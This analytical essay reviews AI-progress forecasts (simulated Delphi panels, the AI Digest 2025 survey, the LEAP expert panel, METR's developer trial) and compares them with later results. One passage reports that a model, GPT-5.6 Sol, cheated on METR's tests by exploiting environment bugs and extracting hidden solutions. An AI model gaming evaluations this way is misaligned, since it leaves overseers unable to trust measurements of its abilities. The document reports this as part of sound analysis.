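In one case, the reasons did reveal the problem. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that they pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average payment across all successful attacks. Read literally, that is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel started with that figure. The human specialists had all taken the question to mean the amount when a victim pays. Once Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit, every simulated expert started within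 6% of $550,000.

In any Delphi exercise, an outlier can't tell from feedback that gives only the group's numbers whether the others know something or have misread the question. The fifth simulated expert in the Claude panel interpreted the question as the specialists did and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported an average of $254,000 and one notably high estimate, the expert called itself an outlier and cut its answer to $275,000. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel was also an outlier, but guessed that the others had understood the question differently and kept its answer.

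The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than their biographies suggest. In the second study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round and 0.5 points after mediation. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 at the end. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

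They also tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking each to predict an agent's score on a security benchmark from other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4 to 6 points on average, while using the other agents' average score as the prediction would have been off by 12 to 20. This is evidence of accuracy in predicting one benchmark score from others, but it doesn't test how accurately the panels can use benchmark scores to predict performance on messy projects, which is where the specialists disagreed.

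Lorenz and Fritz accept this, and count agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that the human answers are themselves an uncertain standard, since groups of experts diverge so much. They also consider it circular to ask language models to estimate what language models can do. The models were trained on much the same literature that the specialists read, so the two sets of estimates may agree because they reflect the same mistake.

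Researchers could partly test the panels' estimates by running trials in which some people have a model and others don't, giving everyone the same project, and comparing the results with the estimates. Murray and colleagues note that such trials are expensive, that some trials involving serious crime can't be run realistically, and that trials can't cover models that don't exist yet. Trials of office work would also be expensive and limited to existing models, but they could be run realistically. An employer could give half of a group of temps an agent, hand everyone the same inbox of room requests, and have the manager judge the resulting calendars.

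## Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025, checked against results

Nobody is likely to find out which of the two groups of security specialists was closer to right about the criminals. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, since anyone can look up the score when the date arrives. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited people to forecast several scores for the end of 2025, and 421 did.

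*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents saw a description of each benchmark, human results on it and the best AI score so far, and they could skip any question. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on some of the benchmarks, so later respondents knew more than earlier ones.

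Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of all respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% reported more than five years. Half expected AI to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

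They were therefore mostly well-informed enthusiasts, with a few experienced forecasters. Nobody selected them for their knowledge or forecasting record, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to read the newsletter. Conventional experts can also be inaccurate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 on a hard programming benchmark, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

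### Computer use

Only one of the five benchmarks, *OSWorld*, tests ordinary computer work. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected its 369 tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience. An agent gets an instruction and a Linux computer, often with a file already open, and uses a browser, a mail program, a spreadsheet, an image editor and similar software. One instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." When the agent stops, a program written for that task checks the state of the computer. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each. The best model in April 2024 completed 12.2%.

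By the time of the survey the best score had doubled to 24.5%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, which would have closed about three-quarters of the gap between AI and the students. The actual result was 72.6%, which closed the gap completely. Epoch AI had first reported 66.3%, and correcting that figure doubled the forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13.

It is hard to say how much of that error is due to the forecasters, because the benchmark changed during the year. In July 2025 its developers revised most of the instructions and scoring programs and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. On the page for Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market tied to the survey question, one trader compared scores on the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36%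 to about 31%. These shifts of 5 to 10 points are nearly as large as the forecast error. Eli Lifland, who was responsible for settling the survey questions, first said he would try to estimate a score on the original version. The market eventually resolved to 70–80%, after traders had concluded that the revised version counted.

The eleven forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) did better than the survey's respondents, with half a year more progress to draw on. By June 2025, their median forecast was 72.3%, almost exactly the final figure.

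### The other four benchmarks

The table gives the median forecasts for the other benchmarks, along with the starting scores from before o3. On RE-Bench, the agent's starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
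| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | Security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

Across the four benchmarks scored in per cent, including OSWorld, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, a good result for a year in which scores rose so much. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by 40 points.

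Respondents underestimated scores in computer use and security, overestimated them in software repair, and were about right in mathematics and machine learning. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern by type of task. Computer use and security both require agents to find their way around an unfamiliar system, but agents also work through many steps in software repair and machine learning, where respondents did not underestimate scores.

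The near-perfect forecast for mathematics is also partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3 was around 30 points too low and the median after it around 10 points too high, which puts the medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The earlier median was out of date before the survey closed, because o3 had already scored 24%. If o3 had appeared a few weeks earlier or later, the mix of answers would have been different and the combined forecast would probably have missed. The machine-learning result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model's score on five of the seven problems, and stronger models may not have been tested.

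### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. On Cybench, where the error was largest, Epoch AI finds that many argued only that the puzzles were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought laboratories would not publish high scores, because hacking skill invites scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 puzzles the company had set up.

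Binksmith and colleagues had also given the respondents an outdated starting score. They reported the best result on Cybench as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 27 points above the 35% starting score. If respondents had predicted the same gain from 45%, the median forecast would have been 72%, with half the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the starting score was too high. After o3's announcement, the reference figure rose to 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned that scores already that high would soon approach 90%. But o3's score counted the best of five attempts at each problem, and the organisers later ruled that only single attempts qualified. The best qualifying score at the end of December was 62%. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, made a similar mistake from the same starting point.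 It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On FrontierMath, the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, whose figure settled the question, later measured o3 at closer to 19%.

Where the starting score was too low, the forecast was too low, and where it was too high, later forecasts tended to be too high. We would expect this if people add a plausible year of progress to the figure in front of them. The effect isn't uniform, since some respondents who saw only the 55% on SWE-bench Verified will have pulled that median down. Checking the starting figures may improve a panel's forecasts more than finding better experts.

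Forecasters disagreed about what OSWorld's tasks required. Optimists saw engineering problems that researchers would solve with enough work. Pessimists thought agents would have to read the screen well, which language models were bad at. The pessimists were right about the models, but many of the tasks turned out not to require reading the screen well.

### People with short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the organisers' scale, where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.01 and the second 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, which may be why neither group did much better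 overall.

The AI Futures Project, which helped write the survey, observes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the respondents' median year for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right. Naively, it says, this would put AI on track for 2030. The equal scores of the two groups weaken even this naive inference, because people who gave later dates forecast the same benchmarks just as well, and one could as easily cite their dates. A year of benchmark scores also can't settle whether benchmarks leave out most of what matters. As Epoch AI points out, a person who thinks they do can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

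### What a high score on OSWorld shows

OSWorld's tasks are realistic but mostly short. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI cites an analysis of the fewest steps (clicks, keystrokes and text entries) each task needs. The median is six. One six-step task is to colour an image's background green. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. One 104-step task is to mark a class's multiple-choice papers and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

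If a typical task takes six steps, a score of 72.6% corresponds to about 95% accuracy per step. If steps were independent, that would give 34% for a twenty-step job like the room bookings, so an accurate forecast of OSWorld leaves longer work open. (The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.)

Epoch AI's reviewers judged that an agent could do about 15% of the benchmark's tasks entirely by typing commands, and could replace most of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. For example, an agent asked to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above can write a few lines of code instead of selecting cells. The pessimists could hardly have known this, because the description they were given stressed screenshots. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent could handle a booking page with no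 such shortcut.

The reviewers were surprised by how often the hardest part of a task was working out what the instruction meant. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, the centre and the left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group, so it's unclear whether to align the whole group. One reviewer thought the instruction hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed correctly that the scoring program required aligning only the text in the top box. The more familiar the reviewers were with the usual conventions for slides, images or code, the less often they found an instruction hopeless.

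They estimated that ambiguity affected at most 28% of tasks, because the students had completed 72%. They were too confident in that limit. It would hold if people failed every ambiguous task, but the slide example shows that a person can guess right. The students also failed for other reasons, including errors in the benchmark, so the true share could be above or below 28%.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scoring program also requires pick-up and return at noon. In another, a user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big, and an agent can pass by shrinking them to an unreadable size. Another 10% of tasks rely on live websites, which can change at any time.

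Agents have continued to improve. On 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a best score of 90.2%, with 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. If 28% of tasks are ambiguous, an agent that scores 90.2% must be guessing correctly on at least 65% of those. That skill is useful, though the tasks are public and developers may have trained their models on the tasks' conventions. It also differs from the skill needed for a vague office request, because the scoring program checks only the final state of the computer, so an agent gains nothing by asking what the user meant. The exception to guessing is the 8% of tasks that are impossible, where the agent earns its point by reporting that it can't do them. These tasks are the closest to Meeting Rooms, the OECD item in which someone has to be turned down.

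### Revenue and public concern

The survey's forecasts were less accurate on questions other than benchmark scores. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

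An outdated starting figure again explains part of the error. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 report on OpenAI, but the year-end total was probably about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from faster growth than forecasters expected.

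Respondents could add a range they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world outcomes. Revenue, like the quantities on which the security specialists disagreed most, also has no upper limit. Forecasters missed two real-world outcomes in opposite directions, which doesn't show that they generally overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on the world.

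The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so a single case is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could settle that question.

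### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. For agents, they asked respondents how quickly METR's time horizon will double. For each record-setting model, the organisers draw a trend line through the record-setting models of the previous twelve months and calculate the doubling time from its slope. The respondents' median forecasts do not appear to have been published. The correct answers to most questions depend on the situation on 31 December. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the chance of a doubling time under four months at about 53%.

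Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark and far too low for revenue. For the end of 2026, she expects a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks and stood at 154 when she wrote. In April, the odds on the Manifold market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174.

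The forecast of 24 hours may be impossible to check properly because it is well beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable values. Cotra warned that METR would need new tasks to measure such a long horizon. But one trader noticed that METR's enlarged task collection gives higher figures for late 2025, which makes growth during 2026 look slower. A forecast can therefore fail because the measurement changed, as may have happened with OSWorld.

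Cotra also made forecasts about work much closer to the room bookings. She gives about an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 AI will be able to organise a child's birthday party for some 20 guests, which means finding a date, writing the invitations, tracking replies and ordering food that fits the budget and everyone's dietary restrictions. She is about as confident that it won't be able to organise a typical wedding for 100 by then, which would involve finding a venue and negotiating with caterers and photographers. Neither task has a scoring program, and where a direct test is too difficult, she intends to rely on the judgement of friends who know current AI well.

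## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on task length

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of experts about once a month. The institute selected the experts itself, whereas AI Digest's respondents were mostly newsletter readers who chose to take part, and Cotra's forecasts are one person's.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited 339 experts, including much-cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered one of the early surveys, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from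 industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, whereas the OECD's panels were made up of them. The categories also leave out people who know office work from doing it, such as a manager who handles room bookings.

In the same survey, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the American public answered the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament run for a US intelligence research agency. That tournament was about geopolitics, so their record shows general forecasting skill, not skill at forecasting AI. Most of the members of the public had taken an active part in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

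For an event that either happens or doesn't, panelists give a probability. For a quantity they usually give three values. The median is the value that they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. They expect the outcome to fall below their 25th percentile one time in four, and below their 75th percentile three times in four. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 and gave 9% as the 25th percentile, which amounts to a 75% chance of at least 9%. (The panelists had seen a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the source put it nearer 4%. Outdated starting figures are evidently hard to avoid.)

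The institute takes the middle answer to each question separately, so the "median expert" may be a different panelist each time.

### The forecasts of April and May 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

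| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI reaches 80% success on software tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' median of 3.4 hours fits METR's older, slower trend. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching the median by the end of 2026 takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is the pace that METR first reported in 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023, which would have brought the record to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Both paces are for 50% horizons, but METR finds that the trend at 80% is very similar.

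The experts' date for 8-hour tasks is harder to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. If the record stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours during 2030 would require each doubling to take 29 to 39 months. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

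Many experts may expect progress to slow down that much. But the two medians may come from different people, and forecasts of dates are skewed toward later years in a way that forecasts of current-year scores are not. An expert who sees a 45% chance of 2027 or 2028, and otherwise expects a long stall, could still give 2030 as the median. The wording may also have mattered, because "8 hours or more" includes 50-hour tasks. A panelist who pictured those would want a much better agent than an agent whose fitted curve crosses 80% at eight hours.

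### Later measurements

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had doubled within three weeks of the survey's start. The new record was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

The question stays open until 31 December, and the 18-minute gap between Mythos Preview's 80% horizon and the experts' median is too small for the measurement to resolve. METR (2026) explains that the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as models solve more of the tasks. Its correction in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% change in Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would be 37 minutes, twice the gap to the experts' median. Naam, writing in November, gives about 4 hours for the same model at the same success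 rate, which would put it above the medians of all three groups.

The next prominent measurement came in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and that METR considered neither figure reliable. If these are 50% horizons and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as it typically is, the model's 80% horizon was either a little over two hours or more than 54 hours. The lower figure is below every group's median, and the higher one is far above the eight hours that the experts expected in 2030.

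The figure of 3.4 hours will very probably turn out too low, because several stronger models have been released since Mythos Preview and some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America.

Even eight hours may already be within reach on METR's scale. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He says this gives a horizon 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes with 80% success in OpenAI's own research. He puts those tasks at about 16 minutes, which implies a horizon of nearly nine hours. Nobody has measured that horizon; it is extrapolated from other benchmarks. Naam trusts the 16-minute figure more. The equivalent figure for Google's internal tasks is about nine minutes.

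Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. This makes sense for estimating how good the model is, but the lower, unadjusted figure is more relevant to how it handles vague requests, because that estimate should include ambiguous tasks.

OpenAI's own estimates also fall well short of 80% at these lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and on tasks of two to four hours from 23% to 46%. A straight line through the two figures for the longer tasks reaches 80% around the end of 2027, close to the superforecasters' date, but two points are weak evidence of a trend. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and in 25% of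 those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Panelists who forecast success on "8-hour tasks" without being told the type of work therefore have to guess the mix of tasks.

### A coding forecast that a model has already passed

In LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. It adds that experts and superforecasters in an earlier study also underestimated scores on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

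A reader's comment under the institute's report makes the jump look smaller. The set had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Until then, the four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some model could solve. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky score like that is more likely to appear when the record is the best result from many models. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the recorded score, but the small sample weakens the inference that the experts were wrong about ability by a factor of more than two.

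If the panel's medians were as likely to be too high as too low, scores on four independent benchmarks would all exceed them one time in sixteen. These four are not independent, because general improvements in models raise scores on all of them. AI Digest's respondents made the opposite error on software repair, forecasting too high a score.

Early outcomes are biased towards showing underestimates. A forecast of the highest score by some date can prove too low on any day before then, but nobody can show that it was too high until the date has passed. A count of the settled 2026 forecasts in November 2026 will therefore include only underestimates, even if the panel errs equally often in both directions. A fair count is possible only after 31 December, and for the 2030 forecasts that is years away. Even then, experts who underestimated AI on programming problems could be overestimating it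 on vague office work.

The panelists have changed their wider expectations of AI only a little. In its first and eighth surveys, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

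In the eighth survey, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The median of 3.4 hours does not show how unsure each expert was or how much the experts disagreed. Murphy and colleagues separated these two sources of variation using every question in the first three surveys on which panelists gave a range. On average, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts.

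An invented example shows what that means. Two experts forecast the share of room-booking inboxes that an agent will sort out correctly at the end of next year. Anna thinks that 20% and 40% are equally likely, and Ben thinks the same of 40% and 60%. Each is unsure by 10 points either way, so the variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Their averages are 30% and 50%, each 10 points from the joint average of 40%, so the variance between them is also 100. Pooling the forecasts gives a one-in-four chance of 20%, an even chance of 40% and a one-in-four chance of 60%, with a variance of 200:

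total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' averages

Half of the variation comes from Anna's and Ben's own uncertainty, and half from their disagreement. An office that consulted only Anna would see a standard deviation of 10 points instead of the pooled forecast's 14, and would think 60% impossible. If Anna had been certain of 30% and Ben of 50%, all the variation would come from their disagreement, and at least one of them would have to be wrong.

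Recruiting more experts like these would make the estimates of the two halves more precise but would not shrink either half. The 49% and 51% are averages over many questions, so the split on time horizons could be quite different. Both figures also depend on assumptions about how each expert's probability is spread beyond the outer two of the three percentiles, because the percentiles don't specify this and variance is sensitive to extreme values.

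Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy specialists, and few of these were statistically significant. The large differences are between individuals. When the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

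### Forecasts of what the panel will say

Some of LEAP's questions have no benchmark or statistic to settle them. One of these described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, AI remains a useful assistant and is little better than in 2025. Reality will match none of the scenarios exactly, so the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one was the closest.

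The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one. Readers objected that the figures were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might well have a 90% chance of victory.

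Two experts can give the same answer here and believe very different things. Suppose one thinks there is a 30% chance that changes will be so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that none do. Another is certain that progress will be middling, but that 30% of the panelists will choose "rapid" anyway because they are easily impressed. Both expect "rapid" to get 30% of the vote on average, but the first thinks it has a 30% chance of winning and the second thinks it has none. It is also unclear what the first expert should enter, since the question asked for a percentage of panelists and the most likely percentage is zero.

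The institute accepted the criticism. By 25 November 2025, two weeks after publication, it had changed both the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the false statement, but the experts' own probabilities for the three scenarios remain unknown because nobody had asked for them.

In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute again used the panel as judge, but this time it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median answer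 of 80%.

Panelists then estimated the year, assuming that this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because these dates assume that such a system will arrive, the experts' medians imply only a 40% overall chance of one by 2050 (an 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does). On the same medians, the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

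## Forecasts of how much AI would speed up programmers

LEAP's panelists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do by itself. In the first half of 2025, METR asked economists and machine-learning researchers how much time experienced programmers would save on their own work if they could use AI. METR was partway through a randomised trial to measure this and did not yet know the result.

### Real tasks and a coin toss

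For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

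Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to break up any that would take more than about two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use generative AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

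The developers had to define the tasks before the toss because AI can inflate other measures of output. People who use it may write longer code, or split the same work into more pieces, without getting more done.

The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for but not time spent waiting for the review. For tasks with screen recordings, the recordings gave almost the same result as the developers' reports.

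Becker and colleagues then fitted this equation:

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F*

*T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The estimated effect of AI on time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means that tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed. Including the forecast corrects for a chance difference in the random assignment, which gave slightly longer tasks to the AI group (an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 for the group without AI). A simple comparison of average times would have shown an increase of 34%.

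### What people expected and what happened

The table compares the forecasts with the result. The 95% confidence interval is from METR (2026).

| | People | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 34 | 39% less |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 54 | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 16 | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 16 | 20% less |
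| Measured result | 16 | 19% more (interval: 2% to 39% more) |

None of the 54 machine-learning researchers expected AI to slow the developers down. The least optimistic predicted no change, and the middle half expected AI to reduce the time taken by 20% to 56%. The economists' forecasts ranged from 80% less time to 82% more.

A vague question is unlikely to explain the forecasters' error. They received a list of the projects, a description of the developers and an explicit example of a result in which AI doubled the working time. METR also offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. It wrongly told them that 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, when the true share was 44%, but the lower figure should have made them more cautious.

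Earlier experiments gave forecasters reason for optimism. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same set task, and AI saved about 21% of the time, though with a wide confidence interval. In another experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. They could see the automatic tests that their program had to pass, so the task left very little unspecified. Forecasters who relied on such results would have greatly overestimated the speedup on mature projects with demanding reviewers.

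The developers overestimated how much AI would help in general, but their forecasts were still informative. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They could also tell which tasks suited AI better, since it slowed them down less on tasks where they expected it to help more, and not at all on those where they expected to save at least a third of the time.

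This overestimate probably caused some of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore AI, so access to it should have slowed them down only if they misjudged when to use it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster, but others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor.

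### What the task descriptions left out

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, and the researchers warn against relying on any single comparison.

The likely cause most closely related to under-specification is knowledge that the developers had and the AI lacked. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and said it was very hard to give the model that kind of context. Another compared AI to a new contributor to the project. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents' success at tasks on METR's own software matched the time the tasks took outside contractors much better than the time they took METR's engineers. But the trial's only evidence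 for this cause is such remarks, some of them answers to pointed questions, and nobody measured how much unwritten knowledge each task required.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that familiarity with the work mattered. Before the coin toss, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks that required little documentation. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate, and they collected the ratings for only the second half of the tasks. The result supports the explanation about unwritten knowledge only indirectly. Experts may also be hard to speed up simply because they already work fast.

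Quality standards probably also explain part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions in Cursor, and all reported having to modify AI-written code. One complained about its conventions and style. In recordings of tasks done with AI, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the working time. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, that is about 11% of the time it would have taken without AI, so clean-up alone cannot account for the slowdown.

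METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides more direct evidence on standards. Agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of formatting, missing tests or poor quality. Some of these standards, such as formatting rules, may well be written down elsewhere in the project, even if the task description omits them. The agents worked alone, so the experiment shows that the problem is common but does not measure how much time the developers in the trial lost to it.

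The scope of a loosely defined task can also expand. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code per hour that they had forecast the task would take without it, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). If some of the extra code was useful, part of the extra time went into additional work. But AI slowed developers less if they said it had led them to expand their tasks, which counts against this explanation.

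The trial may understate AI's problems with vague work. The two-hour guideline made the tasks shorter than the developers' usual ones, and probably better defined. Becker and colleagues don't know which way this biased the result, because clear tasks are easier for both experts and AI.

### Sixteen developers with little practice

The blogger lmorchard objected that the study had a small sample and a very specific setting, and that its result contradicted his own experience of coding with AI. METR accepts that the result is specific to its setting and says AI may well save time on new projects or in unfamiliar code. But personal experience is weak evidence against the trial, because the participants misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 39 percentage points.

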